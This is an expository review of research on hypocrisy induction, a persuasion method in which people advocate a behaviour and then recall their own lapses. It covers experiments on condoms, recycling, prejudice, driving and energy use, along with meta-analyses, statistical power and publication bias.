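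If discomfort drives the change, the students who had gone through both steps and had nothing else to blame for it should volunteer more than the other three groups. Fried and Aronson found this pattern. Those students volunteered more often, and for longer blocks of time, than students who had only given the speech. Students who had gone through both steps but had also answered the questions about the room volunteered no more than those who had only given the speech.

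Priming does not easily explain this result. Both hypocrisy groups gave the same kind of speech and made the same kind of list, so recycling should have been equally present in their minds. They differed in whether they had a harmless explanation for feeling uneasy, such as an overly warm room. Having that explanation does not make a favorable attitude harder to recall, so if recall were all that mattered, the two groups should have volunteered equally.

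Priming could still explain the result if the questions about the room distracted students from thinking about recycling. Zanna and Cooper's experiment was less open to this objection because the same pill increased attitude change when students expected it to relax them, which distraction could not explain. Fried and Aronson's experiment had no comparable condition, but researchers could add one by telling some students that the lighting was meant to be soothing. If discomfort is the motive, these students should volunteer even more than students who were told nothing about the lighting.

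Priming may still play a part despite this result. In their paper on the condom sale, which Fointiat quotes, Stone and colleagues accepted that the procedure has to remind people of the connection between their self-concept and their behavior, but they thought people act because of the motivation this creates. Fried and Aronson's experiment supports this view, since noticing the contradiction changes little if people can attribute the resulting unease to the room.

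Misattribution also doesn't show what the discomfort is about. Someone could blame the lighting for her discomfort whether she felt bad because she had contradicted herself, because she thought less of herself or because she had added to a landfill. She could also misattribute ordinary guilt, which is known to make people more helpful. In a 1969 experiment by Carlsmith and Gross, students who believed they had given another person electric shocks were more willing than others to make telephone calls for a campaign to save redwood trees. They had not advocated anything, and the calls did not help the person they thought they had hurt.

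Fried and Aronson also used a lenient measure of behavior. They counted offers to make telephone calls for a recycling organization, which a student could do while still throwing her own bottles in the trash. Volunteering is consistent with the speech, but it doesn't correct the failures on the list. This matters for self-affirmation theory because making the calls falls somewhere between correcting the lapse and doing a different kind of good deed.

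### Buying condoms or giving to the homeless

Stone, Wiegand and colleagues separated those two responses. The team included Aronson and Cooper, who disagreed about the cause of dissonance. In the first of their two experiments, students went through the hypocrisy procedure for condom use. Some could then only donate money to a project for the homeless, while others could donate or buy condoms.

Donating shows that the student is generous, but it doesn't resolve her hypocrisy, because she is no more careful about AIDS than before. If hypocrisy damages self-worth in general, donating should repair it as well as buying condoms would.

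| What the students could do | Donated | Bought condoms |
|---|---|---|
| Donate only | 83% | Not offered |
| Donate or buy condoms | 13% | 78% |

When donating was the only option, most students did so, which fits Steele's theory. But when students could also buy condoms, 78% bought them and 13% donated. The groups were probably small. The smallest group that yields both percentages has 23 members, of whom 18 bought condoms and 3 donated. With those numbers, the 95% confidence intervals would run from about 58% to 90% for buying and from about 5% to 32% for donating, so the preference for condoms would still be clear.

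Condoms and donations might not have been equally good ways to restore self-worth. If students cared more about being responsible in their sex lives than about being charitable, buying condoms would have affirmed their self-worth more, and Steele's theory could explain the preference too. The second experiment addressed this by making the unrelated option involve a quality that mattered more to participants' overall self-worth than the one in which they had been hypocritical. They still tended to choose the option that corrected the hypocrisy. If they had only wanted to feel good about themselves in general, they should have chosen the unrelated option.

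The two experiments are evidence against a strong version of self-affirmation theory, in which all sources of self-worth are interchangeable. They are consistent with a weaker version, in which people will make do with an unrelated good deed if they cannot easily correct the behavior. Steele had argued that affirmation can be enough, which does not require that people prefer it. Participants may also have chosen condoms simply because they had just spent an hour on the subject. The experiments measured what people chose but did not test whether donating relieved their discomfort. To test that, researchers would have to offer condoms to the donors afterwards and see whether they had lost interest.

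Another 1997 study, by Blanton, Cooper and colleagues, suggests that the content of an affirmation matters. Students wrote essays against funding services for disabled people, although most of them supported the funding. Praising their creativity reduced the change in their attitudes, as Steele would predict, but praising their compassion increased it. This fits Aronson's account, which implies that writing an uncompassionate essay is more uncomfortable for people who have been told they are compassionate.

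The 83% who donated to the homeless matches the share of the hypocrisy group that bought condoms in the 1994 experiment, so donating seems to have been about as attractive to students in that position as buying condoms had been. If the easiest way for people to feel better is unrelated to the behavior a campaign targets, they may take it and go on as before. This is a reason to make the intended change available on the spot, as the researchers did by selling condoms at the end of the session.

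### Can a good cause have bad consequences?

Thibodeau and Aronson (1992), in *Taking a Closer Look*, argued that hypocrisy induction refutes Cooper and Fazio's New Look, which holds that dissonance requires an unwanted result for which the person is responsible. Such a result is easy to find in induced compliance, because the student has deceived somebody or helped a policy she opposes. In hypocrisy induction, she has sincerely urged teenagers to protect themselves against a fatal disease, and if her speech has any effect, it may save lives. Since the procedure still seems to arouse dissonance, Thibodeau and Aronson concluded that bad consequences cannot be necessary.

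Cooper, in a reply he developed with Jeff Stone, argued that Thibodeau and Aronson had looked for harm in the speech, when it came from the past behavior that the reminder step brings to mind. The speech may be harmless, but a student who remembers having sex without a condom remembers freely choosing to do something she knew could lead to AIDS or an unwanted pregnancy. The same reasoning applies to swimmers who wasted water in a drought and to students who threw away bottles.

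The reply makes the New Look compatible with the results, but it raises two difficulties. The first is that if the memory of a risky choice causes the dissonance, recalling it should be enough without a speech. In the condom sale, however, students who only recalled their lapses bought condoms less often than those who also gave the speech. Cooper could answer that the speech, with its facts about AIDS, made students realize how serious the consequences were. The shower experiment fits his view better, because the survey alone shortened showers nearly as much as the flyer alone.

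The other difficulty is that most of the students, as far as they knew, had not caught AIDS or become pregnant, though they could have. If a possible consequence is enough to cause dissonance, it is harder to explain why Cooper and Worchel's students changed their attitudes only when the listener believed the lie, since all of them had told a lie that could have deceived somebody. The cases do differ, because a student whose listener was not persuaded knew that the lie had done no harm, whereas a student who had skipped condoms might still worry about an infection. But the New Look then has to cover fear of an unknown outcome as well as responsibility for a known one, and fewer results could contradict this broader theory.

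Harmon-Jones and colleagues (1996) tested the New Look more directly, in an experiment that did not involve hypocrisy. Students tasted an unpleasant drink, wrote that they liked it and threw the note away, so it could not mislead anyone. Those who had felt free to refuse rated the drink more favorably afterward than those who had not. This is evidence against the New Look, because a discarded note seems to have no bad consequences. But the comparison also depends on the freedom to refuse, so the doubts that the 2024 replication raised about that effect apply here as well as to the evidence for the New Look.

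### The explanations that remain

These experiments count most against priming, at least as a complete explanation. The evidence comes largely from a single recycling study, and finding no difference between two small groups does not prove that they were the same. Misattribution may have weakened the motive without removing it. Still, an explanation that involves no discomfort has trouble accounting for any drop at all. Researchers later added direct measures of discomfort, which provide a separate check.

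Self-consistency theory fits all the results, but so does the New Look once it includes the consequences of past behavior. Festinger's original theory also fits, because it requires only inconsistency. The three are hard to tell apart because the procedure has people recall behavior that involves all three proposed causes of dissonance. A student who recalls not using a condom recalls something that contradicts her speech, reflects badly on her and could have hurt someone.

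To separate these explanations, researchers would need to study lapses that have some of these features but not others. Suppose someone urges others to vote, then remembers staying home from an election that was decided by 50,000 votes. She has been a hypocrite, but her absence did not affect the result. The New Look would have difficulty explaining why she became more likely to vote next time, while self-consistency would have difficulty if only people who remembered missing a close election changed.

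Stone and Cooper (2001), in *A Self-Standards Model of Cognitive Dissonance*, tried to reconcile self-consistency, self-affirmation and the New Look. They pointed out that all three theories begin with a person doing something and then judging it against a standard. In their model, the effect of self-esteem depends on which standard comes to mind. People who judge themselves by what nearly everyone considers right should feel dissonance whatever their self-esteem, while people who judge themselves by their own expectations should feel more of it if they expect more of themselves. Good qualities unrelated to the act can reduce the discomfort, but only if people think of them.

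For hypocrisy induction, the model implies that a speech for a widely accepted cause should affect people with high and low self-esteem alike, because the speech supplies the shared standard. This gives social approval a larger role than it had in Aronson's account. *When combining injunctive and descriptive norms strengthens the hypocrisy effect* describes a later explanation centered on the gap between a person's behavior and a social norm.

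## Other behaviors, and cases where people rationalized instead (1998–2022)

From the late 1990s, researchers tried hypocrisy induction on prejudice, speeding, exercise and plastic bag use, among other things, and it often produced the change Aronson would have predicted. But in several experiments people felt uncomfortable and didn't change their behavior, or even lowered their opinion of the cause. Those failures suggest which details of the procedure matter.

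### Prejudice, speeding and exercise

Prejudice is an unusual case because people may not notice their own lapses. Son Hing, Li and Zanna (2002), in *Inducing Hypocrisy to Reduce Prejudicial Responses among Aversive Racists*, looked for students who scored low on questionnaires about prejudice toward Asians but high on indirect measures of it. Psychologists call such people aversive racists. All the students wrote an essay on why minority students deserve fair treatment, and some then described occasions when they had reacted negatively to an Asian person. Later, the students recommended how to divide a budget cut among student clubs, including one for Asian students.

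Aversive racists who had recalled their lapses felt more guilt and discomfort than those who had only written the essay, and they recommended a smaller cut for the Asian club. Recalling lapses made little difference among students who scored low on both kinds of measure. These students had less to correct, which fits the idea that the procedure works by exposing a real gap between principles and conduct. But the budget is a lenient measure, because a student can be generous to a club on paper without treating Asian people any differently in person. Researchers returned to discrimination, and also studied bullying, in experiments in 2022 and 2023.

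Fointiat applied the procedure to speed limits in *I know what I have to do, but* (2004). She also gave participants feedback that either threatened or strengthened their view of themselves, and the results suggested that the threat made the procedure more effective. Fointiat worked within Aronson's self-consistency account, but the finding fits better with Steele's self-affirmation theory, in which praise should make hypocrisy easier to bear. Or the threatening feedback may simply have added discomfort of its own.

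*Development and Evaluation of a Hypocrisy Induction Intervention for Exercise* (Lee, 2016), a dissertation at the University of South Florida, reports a small randomized trial in which 60 people went through the procedure and 60 received no intervention. The first group had stronger intentions to exercise afterwards (d = 0.43, 95% CI roughly 0.07 to 0.79). Differences in physical activity over the following week, measured by self-report and an objective measure, also favored the intervention (d = 0.21 to 0.35), but none was significant.

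A trial of this size has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if its size (d) is about 0.5 or more. Detecting an effect of 0.35 would take almost 130 people per group, and an effect of 0.21 would take more than 350. The trial therefore cannot rule out a modest increase in exercise. As in the condom studies, the evidence is stronger for a change in intentions than for a change in behavior. Because the control group did nothing, the advocacy step alone might have raised the intentions.

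Lee also found that the procedure raised self-reported exercise more among people with lower self-esteem. This again fits Steele's account better than Aronson's. But since these were self-reports, self-esteem may have influenced what people told the researcher as well as what they did.

### Plastic bags in a Paris supermarket

In the shower experiment, swimmers went straight from the procedure to the showers. Rubens, Gosling and colleagues tested what happens when time passes between the procedure and the behavior, and whether the reminder adds anything to a public commitment (*Being a Hypocrite or Committed While I Am Shopping?*, 2015).

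The researchers stopped people entering a supermarket in Paris and asked them to sign a poster. According to Pacific Standard's *Quick Study*, the poster read, "Stop using plastic bags. If I can do it, so can you." The researchers asked half of the signers whether they ever used plastic bags, and all of them admitted that they did, at least occasionally. The other signers were not asked this, and a control group neither signed nor answered anything. At the checkout, the researchers noted who took a free plastic bag.

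Shoppers who had only signed the poster were more likely than the control group to do without the free bags and buy a reusable one, but those who had signed and then admitted their lapses took plastic bags at the same rate as the control group.

The reminded shoppers took more plastic bags than the shoppers who had only signed, but no more than shoppers whom nobody had approached. A supermarket that used the full procedure would have wasted its effort, but it would not have increased the number of bags. The result is sometimes made to look worse than this. Hallsworth (2025), in *The Hypocrisy Trap*, a book that recommends the procedure with some cautions, writes that the reminded shoppers ended up taking more plastic bags.

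Rubens and colleagues suggested that the reminded shoppers had justified their past behavior by the time they reached the cash register, and so felt no need to change it. The delay is a plausible explanation, because the slogan and survey question closely resembled those at the swimming pool, where the reminder at least did no harm. But the researchers didn't compare shorter and longer delays, and the two experiments also differed in country, behavior and participants.

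Another explanation is that signing the poster changes a shopper's self-image. She may begin to think of herself as someone who avoids plastic bags and act accordingly at the checkout. If the next question makes her say that she uses them, the new self-image may not last long enough to affect what she does. Asking shoppers at the checkout how serious a problem plastic bags are would help to distinguish this explanation from excuse-making. Shoppers who had excused themselves should rate the problem as less serious than the control group does, while those who had only lost the new self-image should rate it about the same.

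### Groups that advocate and groups that lapse

In most of these experiments, people advocated and recalled their own lapses alone. In 2008, Fointiat tested whether the advocacy step works better when people do it together. Some students at the University of Provence wrote their own arguments for obeying driving rules, while others developed arguments in a group discussion. Students in both conditions then privately listed their own violations, such as speeding. A third group only wrote arguments, and a control group did neither. Finally, Fointiat asked everyone to volunteer to distribute flyers for a road safety campaign.

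| Condition | Volunteered |
|---|---|
| Neither step | 4 of 25 (16%) |
| Advocacy only, written alone | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| Both steps, advocacy written alone | 8 of 24 (33%) |
| Both steps, advocacy developed in a group | 14 of 22 (64%) |

Fointiat concluded that both steps are necessary and that group advocacy strengthens the effect. The table supports the second conclusion better than the first. Among students who wrote alone, adding the reminder produced only two more volunteers. To show that the reminder mattered, Fointiat combined the two hypocrisy groups and compared them with the advocacy-only group. The difference (48% against 25%) narrowly missed significance (p = .06), and most of it came from the students who had talked with one another.

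Every student who developed arguments in a group also listed their violations, so the discussion alone may have produced the extra volunteers. Fointiat thought the discussion made students more aware of what others approve of, which is plausible. Students in the same discussion also hear the same arguments and may copy one another. If the discussions had three to five members, as the sessions in the advocacy-only condition did, the 22 students formed only five to seven groups, and a test that treats every student as independent would overstate the evidence. Fointiat could rule out that students in the group condition volunteered more because they recalled more violations, since they and the students who wrote alone both listed about three on average.

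People can also feel uneasy about someone else's hypocrisy. In *Vicarious hypocrisy* (Focella, Stone and colleagues, 2016), participants observed someone who acted hypocritically about using sunscreen, but they were not reminded of their own lapses. The researchers expected people who identify strongly with a group to feel discomfort on behalf of a hypocritical fellow member and to defend the message that the member had failed to live up to.

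They tested this in four experiments:

- In the first, with 161 participants, those who saw a hypocrite from their own group who was similar to them had more favorable attitudes toward sunscreen than those who saw an outsider or a dissimilar member.
- In the second, with 68 participants, the effect was weaker when the researchers first affirmed people's group identity.
- The third, with 64 participants, measured behavior. More of the strongly identified participants acquired sunscreen when the hypocrite seemed to have acted freely than when he or she seemed to have had little choice.
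- In the fourth, with 68 participants, giving people something else to blame for their discomfort reduced the effect on acquiring sunscreen.

The last experiment applied the misattribution method that Fried and Aronson had used to study people's own hypocrisy, and the effect weakened in the same way. So the discomfort does not seem to require a personal failure. However, the groups were small, with at most 34 people per condition in the fourth experiment, assuming the conditions were equal in size.

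McKimmie, Terry and colleagues (2003), in *I'm a hypocrite, but so is everyone else*, made participants feel hypocritical and told them either that other members of their group had behaved the same way or that they had not. Participants changed their attitudes most when they felt part of the group and were told the others had not behaved the same way. Learning that the others were hypocrites too seems to have made the dissonance easier to bear. This gives campaigns a reason to be careful about publicizing ordinary members' lapses to rally others.

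Focella's observers had no lapse of their own to excuse when they saw a member of their group fail, whereas McKimmie's participants had lapsed themselves and knew that others had too. Fointiat's discussion groups may also have done well partly because her students heard one another argue for the driving rules but listed their violations separately, so they learned that others approved of the rules without learning that others broke them. A campaign that asks people to remember their lapses should probably avoid mentioning how common those lapses are. This advice extends McKimmie and colleagues' finding from attitudes to behavior, which they did not test.

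### Who knows about the lapse

In two experiments published in 1998 by Fried, Aronson's co-author on the 1995 recycling experiment, participants argued for recycling and then recalled times when they had failed to recycle. Some did this in a way that identified them personally with their failures. In the first experiment, the procedure unexpectedly had no significant effect on the behavior of the identified participants, even though making their lapses harder to disown might have strengthened the effect.

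Fried ran the second experiment to find out whether these people had felt no dissonance or had dealt with it in another way. Participants whom the procedure had identified with their lapses did seem to feel dissonance, but they responded by deciding that recycling was less important. For a recycling campaign, this is worse than no effect, because people who think less of recycling may be harder to persuade next time.

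The reason may be that people whose lapses are exposed have to defend how others see them. Someone who recalls a lapse privately can start recycling and think of herself as honest again. If others can connect her with the lapse, recycling in future won't make them forget it, but treating recycling as less important makes the lapse look less bad. This is an interpretation, since Fried measured what people did and thought but did not ask what they were trying to protect.

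Based on this finding, researchers and advisers recommend having people advocate in public but reminding them of their own lapses in private. Jeff Stone, who led the condom sale experiment, said in Medical Xpress' *Researcher Finds Teaching Moments in Hypocrisy* (2008) that he thought the procedure works best when people advocate publicly and then discover for themselves that they do not follow their own advice. Hallsworth likewise recommends a quiet and supportive conversation, because people who lose status in front of others will defend themselves.

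Fried's experiments support reminding people of their lapses privately. So does an Australian study that Hallsworth describes, in which a hypocrisy message about using a smartphone while driving worked better online than face to face. But an online message also differs from a conversation in other ways, since people can read it at their own pace and have nobody to argue with. Some experiments with little privacy have also succeeded, such as the shower experiment, in which swimmers admitted their lapses to a stranger in person. Shoppers in Paris made a similar admission but did not change their behavior. A brief admission to a stranger may be private enough in some settings, but no one has established how public it can be before the method stops working.

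Hallsworth adds that the procedure works if it makes people feel guilt and backfires if it makes them feel shame. Psychologists usually define guilt as a feeling about something a person did and shame as a feeling about the kind of person he or she is. Fried's results fit this distinction, but she did not vary the two emotions separately. They are also hard to separate in practice. In *The emotional and attitudinal consequences of religious hypocrisy*, a project with 206 participants, Yousaf and Gobet had people advocate religious behaviors that they had not recently engaged in to their own satisfaction. In the first experiment, the people who did this reported more guilt and more shame than the control group.

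In Yousaf and Gobet's second experiment, a task that let people affirm their religious side removed both feelings. This complicates the advice to be supportive, because support may keep people from becoming defensive, but if it reassures them that they are good people, it may also remove the discomfort that was supposed to make them change. Support that focuses on the next opportunity to act might avoid this, but the experiment did not test that.

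### Describing a lapse or explaining it

How people talk about a lapse can also determine whether they change. *Justifying our own counter-normative behaviors as a route for hypocrisy reduction?* reports two experiments in which participants argued for protecting the environment and then recalled their own environmentally harmful behavior. Some had to describe it, as in the usual procedure, while others had to justify it. In the first experiment, the procedure made people more willing to volunteer only if they had described their lapses. In the second, participants who had justified their lapses reported less discomfort and anxiety than those who had described them.

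These experiments give the clearest evidence that people can make excuses instead of changing their behavior. Both groups had argued for the same cause and thought about their own failures to support it, but their instructions differed. The people given a chance to explain themselves felt better in one experiment and did less in the other.

The finding raises a question about how researchers often run the reminder step. In a passage quoted by Medical Xpress, Stone and his colleague Nicholas Fernandez describe the step as having people examine or list their reasons for not performing the behavior, which can easily lead them to make excuses. However, Eitel and Friend used a checklist of obstacles to condom use as their reminder, and their students still reported less risk later. Checking off an obstacle may be harmless if people then think about how to get around it, while writing a defense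 of their conduct invites them to believe it. Until someone compares the two directly, asking people to describe what happened is safer than asking them to explain why.

Bosone, Chevrier and Zenasni (2022), in *Consistent or inconsistent?*, examined which excuses people use. They recruited participants through social media and analyzed the answers of 222. Everyone read a text about carbon dioxide emissions that stressed individual responsibility and the importance of actions such as eating less meat and driving less. One group then rated how often they had failed to do six environmentally friendly things in the past month. A second group rated how often they had done the same six things, and a control group only read the text. Everyone then answered questions about their feelings, what kept them from changing their habits, and their intentions, in that order.

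| Average rating | Text only | Recalled failures | Recalled successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative emotions | 1.93 | 2.66 | 2.22 |
| Change is unnecessary | 1.94 | 2.62 | 2.32 |
| Lacks the knowledge to change | 3.53 | 4.01 | 2.98 |
| Already does enough | 2.37 | 2.32 | 2.99 |
| Intention to change | 5.39 | 5.39 | 4.91 |

People who had recalled their failures felt considerably worse than the control group (d is about 0.8), but the two groups' average intentions were identical. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for the difference in intentions runs from about −0.4 to +0.4 on a seven-point scale, so the reminder could have had a small effect but probably not a large one. The reminded group also believed more strongly that changing one's habits is unnecessary, by a little over half a standard deviation. Almost nobody in the control group accepted this excuse, and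 the reminded group's average was still low, so most of these people had not come to reject environmentalism.

They also complained most of not knowing what to do, though the difference was significant only against people who had recalled their successes, not against the control group. Bosone and colleagues point out that the complaint might be true. Some people may not know how to cut their emissions, in which case a campaign should give them instructions rather than treat the complaint as an evasion.

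Bosone and colleagues offer three explanations for the missing effect on intentions. The first is that participants had read a text instead of advocating anything. They learned that they fell short of what they should do, but perhaps not of anything they had told others to do. This makes the experiment weak evidence against the full procedure. The second is habit, because people shop, travel and throw things away without much thought. The third is the order of the questions. Participants reported their intentions just after considering a long list of reasons for not changing, so the questionnaire may have given them excuses. Asking half of the participants about their intentions first would test this.

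People who recalled their successes were more inclined than the control group to say that they already did enough. Their intentions were also lower, though not significantly so (p = .07 for the comparison of all three groups). Researchers and campaigners routinely ask people how often they recycle or take the bus to establish a baseline, and the question may leave some respondents satisfied with their record. The survey at the swimming pool avoided this by using the word *always*, so that nearly everyone had to admit to a lapse.

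The number of lapses also matters. Fointiat reports that in another of her experiments the procedure had no effect when participants recalled many serious violations. Bosone and colleagues, whose participants had to consider six behaviors, cite later work by Stone and Fernandez that supports the same conclusion. People who remember two or three lapses can treat them as exceptions and do better. A longer list may suggest to them that they never held the principle, or that it is too late to start following it. The experiments support asking for only a few examples, but they don't show which explanation is correct.

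### Planning a campaign

Anyone using the procedure must first decide who will hear the advocacy. In the 1991 condom experiment, an audience worked better than a private rehearsal. Hallsworth recommends public advocacy with a real purpose, such as a campaign video. The Paris experiment shows that a public statement is not enough to make the rest of the procedure work, and a much larger experiment suggests that the value of publicity depends on what people are thinking about.

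Gamma, Mai and Loock (2020), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Ethical Nudges*, ran a field experiment with 1,377 consumers, aiming to get an energy provider's customers to adopt an online app for tracking their electricity use and getting tips on reducing it. The researchers asked participants about recent lapses, for instance whether they had always switched off the lights in empty rooms in the past three months. They also had them write a sentence or two advocating energy saving, either publicly or privately, and in either abstract or concrete terms. People in the abstract condition read about climate change and future generations and then explained *why* saving energy is important, while those in the concrete condition read tips such as switching appliances off at the plug and then explained *how* to save it.

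Gamma and colleagues argue that making people aware of their hypocrisy sets off two opposing reactions. People may want to act as good environmental citizens, which favors the app, or they may resist changing their habits, which makes the procedure ineffective. The reaction that prevailed depended on both the audience and how people were thinking. Planners therefore cannot assume that a bigger audience always helps, or that a message that works in public will also work in private.

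The main outcome was whether people intended to adopt the app. New registrations rose during the experiment, but technical limits and privacy rules kept the researchers from matching them to the experimental groups. Even with 1,377 participants, the experiment supports conclusions only about intentions, not energy use.

The planner also has to consider how easy the change is. Buying condoms on the way out or shortening a shower one is about to take requires little effort. Changing how one exercises, drives or shops is harder, and people do these things so often that one uncomfortable afternoon may not be enough to change the habit. This seems a sensible reason to start with something simple, but the evidence comes mostly from comparisons between studies, because none of these experiments asked some people to make an easy change and others a hard one.

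Messages meant to arouse dissonance can have little effect even when the change they ask for is easy. In a field experiment with 38,654 customers of a British renewable energy supplier, researchers used such messages to encourage people to switch from paper to online bills. The messages raised the share who switched by only 1.2 percentage points, and among customers with doctorates they lowered it by 6.2 points. The result for that one subgroup may be partly due to chance, and messages alone are weaker than having people advocate something and remember their own lapses. Still, the small average effect is a more realistic guide to what a mass mailing can do than laboratory results are.

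Much of the remaining advice comes from judgment. Hallsworth suggests reminding people of lapses that exactly match the behavior they advocated, had no extenuating circumstances, and are recent enough that people cannot say they have changed since. The experiments on justification make it plausible that such reminders would leave people with fewer excuses, but they did not compare old lapses with recent ones or close matches with loose ones. Bosone and colleagues recommend telling people more about the benefits of changing, to counter an excuse they had observed, the belief that change is unnecessary. They did not test whether such a message removes that excuse.

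There is better evidence for acting quickly. Hallsworth describes an experiment in Vietnam in which children watched a video about eating too much sugar, then recorded a summary of its message for children in other schools. When they chose a milk drink right away, they were less likely to pick a sweetened one than children who had watched a video about transport. The video had less influence on children who spent 15 minutes filling in a questionnaire before choosing. Hallsworth mentions no reminder of the children's own habits, so the result may reflect advocacy more than hypocrisy. It does show that even a 15-minute delay can matter, so the Paris shoppers' walk through the supermarket may have been long enough to weaken the effect.

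## How large the effect is: reviews and meta-analysis (2013–2019)

By the early 2010s researchers had run dozens of experiments on hypocrisy induction. Most were small and their results disagreed, so both supporters and critics of the method could cite experiments in their favor. A systematic review guards against this selective citation because the reviewers decide in advance which studies count, search for all of them and judge their quality. In a meta-analysis they also average the effect sizes, usually giving larger studies more weight.

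### Counting the health studies

Freijy and Kothe (2013), in *Dissonance‐based interventions for health behaviour change*, reviewed 20 studies of everyday health behaviors such as smoking, sun protection and safe sex. They searched for work published up to March 2012 and accepted any procedure based on dissonance. They excluded clinical problems such as eating disorders, for which an earlier meta-analysis had found that programs based mainly on induced compliance worked. According to the National Elf Service, a website that summarizes health research, 14 of the 20 studies used hypocrisy induction and four used induced compliance. In one of the other two, people put effort into a task with little apparent purpose, and in the other, they received information that contradicted their beliefs.

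Most of the studies Freijy and Kothe reviewed found a significant effect on at least one measure of behavior, attitude or intention. The reviewers concluded that hypocrisy induction was the most effective of the procedures and saw no link between the kind of behavior and the chance of success.

Counting a study as a success if it found an effect on "at least one measure" is a generous standard. If a procedure has no effect and a study tests three unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Counting successes also ignores the size of each effect. The ranking of procedures compares one tested in 14 studies with one tested in four and two tested in a single study each, and these studies differed in the behaviors they targeted as well as in the method.

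The reviewers were more worried about the quality of the evidence. They often found a high risk of bias, particularly selection bias, which arises when the groups differ before the experiment begins. Many researchers didn't explain how they had assigned people to groups in enough detail for anyone to check. Seventeen of the studies had mainly female participants, including five with only women, and many recruited college students and relied on self-reports. Freijy and Kothe suggested that gender might change the effect, but this is hard to test with so few men in the samples.

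### Averaging 38 studies

Priolo, Pelt and colleagues (2019), in *Three Decades of Research on Induced Hypocrisy*, reviewed only studies of hypocrisy induction but included every kind of behavior. They looked for unpublished work on research networking sites and by writing to researchers in the field. They found 66 studies carried out between 1984 and 2016 and kept 38, of which 29 were published and nine were unpublished.

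Priolo's team included only studies with at least one group that went through both steps. They excluded induced-compliance studies and experiments in which people watched someone else's hypocrisy, such as Focella's on sunscreen. They also left out groups for which researchers had added something to the standard procedure, such as the students in Fried and Aronson's recycling experiment who could blame their unease on the room. The average therefore describes the effect of the standard procedure without additions that can weaken it.

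The meta-analysis included doctoral theses but not master's theses, which excluded three studies. This rule would also exclude the 1994 Michigan State thesis, which found no benefit. Students have to submit a thesis whatever the result, so theses are one of the places where failed experiments are reported.

Priolo and colleagues found that the procedure increased both intentions and behavior relative to a control group. Bosone and colleagues, who used the meta-analysis to plan their own study, give the figures for intention. Across 19 studies with 1,127 participants, the average effect was r = 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.46. Here r is the correlation between going through the procedure and intending to act. With groups of equal size, it converts to the effect size d as follows:

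d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.70 / √(1 − 0.1225) ≈ 0.75

The interval becomes roughly 0.45 to 1.04. An effect of 0.75 is close to large by the usual convention. If intention scores follow a bell-shaped distribution in each group, the average person who went through the procedure would have a stronger intention than about 77% of the control group.

The confidence interval measures the precision of the average effect, but its width also gives a clue to how much the effect differs between studies. If all 19 studies had the same true effect, 1,127 participants would be enough to place r between about 0.30 and 0.40. The actual interval is more than twice as wide, so the studies seem to differ by more than chance. A rough calculation from this width, treating the studies as equal in size, suggests that 95% of the true effects lie between about r = −0.17 and r = 0.72, with about one in ten below zero.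 This fits a literature in which some experiments produced large changes and others led people to make excuses.

### From intentions to behavior

People who change their intentions do not always change their behavior. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) covers 47 experiments that strengthened people's intentions and then measured their behavior. The experiments used many methods, not only dissonance. On average, a change in intention of d = 0.66 led to a change in behavior of d = 0.36, a little more than half as much.

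If hypocrisy induction follows the same pattern, an effect of 0.75 on intention implies an effect on behavior of about

0.75 × (0.36 / 0.66) ≈ 0.41

This estimate is indirect. The true effect on behavior might be larger, because some of it may not depend on intentions. A swimmer, for example, can turn off the tap without having planned to. The effect might also be smaller, since a person who has just made a speech has reason to report good intentions that she doesn't hold. There is less direct evidence, because only a minority of studies in this field measure behavior, according to *When combining injunctive and descriptive norms strengthens the hypocrisy effect*, which cites the meta-analysis.

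An effect of 0.4 would be useful in practice. Shower times in Dickerson's experiment had a standard deviation of roughly 123 seconds, so 0.4 would mean about 49 seconds less running water in a five-minute shower. Or suppose that 30% of people would buy condoms without any intervention. If willingness to buy follows a bell curve, moving everyone up by 0.4 standard deviations would raise the share to about 45%, which is one extra buyer for every six or seven people who went through the procedure. If the true effect were only 0.2, the share would rise to 37%, or one extra buyer for about every 14 people.

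These gains have to justify the time the session takes. Making a video for high school students takes most of an hour, while a flyer and a short survey take a few minutes.

### How many participants an experiment needs

Statistical power is the chance that an experiment finds a significant effect when a real one of a given size exists. Researchers commonly aim for 80%. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately

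n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% target. For d = 0.4 this gives 2 × 7.84 / 0.16 = 98 participants per group, and a more exact calculation gives 100. The table shows the results for three effect sizes. It includes groups of 30 because the 19 intention studies averaged 59 participants, or about 30 per group if each compared two groups.

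| True effect (d) | Chance of detecting it with 20 per group | With 30 per group | Needed per group for 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 9% | 12% | 394 |
| 0.4 | 23% | 33% | 100 |
| 0.75 | 64% | 81% | 29 |

An experiment with 20 people per group would therefore miss a real effect of 0.4 about three times out of four. The 1991 condom experiment and the shower experiment both had groups of that size, which is why the interval around the shower result was so wide.

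Some later experiments also used small samples. In the 2022 discrimination study *When combining injunctive and descriptive norms strengthens the hypocrisy effect*, researchers divided 80 students among four conditions. They calculated that this gave them 80% power to detect an effect of f = 0.37, where f is the spread of the group means divided by the typical spread within a group. They call an effect of this size medium or large, depending on the convention. A comparison between two of the groups, with about 20 students in each, would need an effect of around d = 0.9 for the same power.

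Testing whether both steps are necessary is even harder. The interaction in a 2 × 2 design combines four averages, each with its own random error, so its variance is twice that of a simple difference between two groups. Detecting an interaction of 0.4 standard deviations takes about 196 people in each of the four groups, or almost 800 in all. With 20 per group, the chance of detecting it is about 14%. Few experiments on hypocrisy induction have been nearly large enough, so failing to find an interaction in any one of them is weak evidence that the steps do not reinforce each other.

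### Publication bias

Low power would matter less if every result were published, because the errors would tend to average out. But journals have long preferred significant results, and researchers often don't write up nonsignificant ones. This publication bias is most damaging when studies are small.

In a hypothetical field where the true effect is d = 0.4 and every experiment has 20 people per group, a difference has to reach about d = 0.64 to be statistically significant. If only the significant experiments are published, their average effect is about 0.8, twice the true value. This can happen without any cheating, because the published experiments are the ones that happened to overestimate the effect. A meta-analysis of them would report the inflated average with a narrow confidence interval, making it look reliable.

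Priolo and colleagues included nine unpublished studies, which gave some protection against publication bias, but a failed experiment can be included only if the researcher who ran it remembers it and is willing to share it. The team also ran statistical checks for different signs of missing studies.

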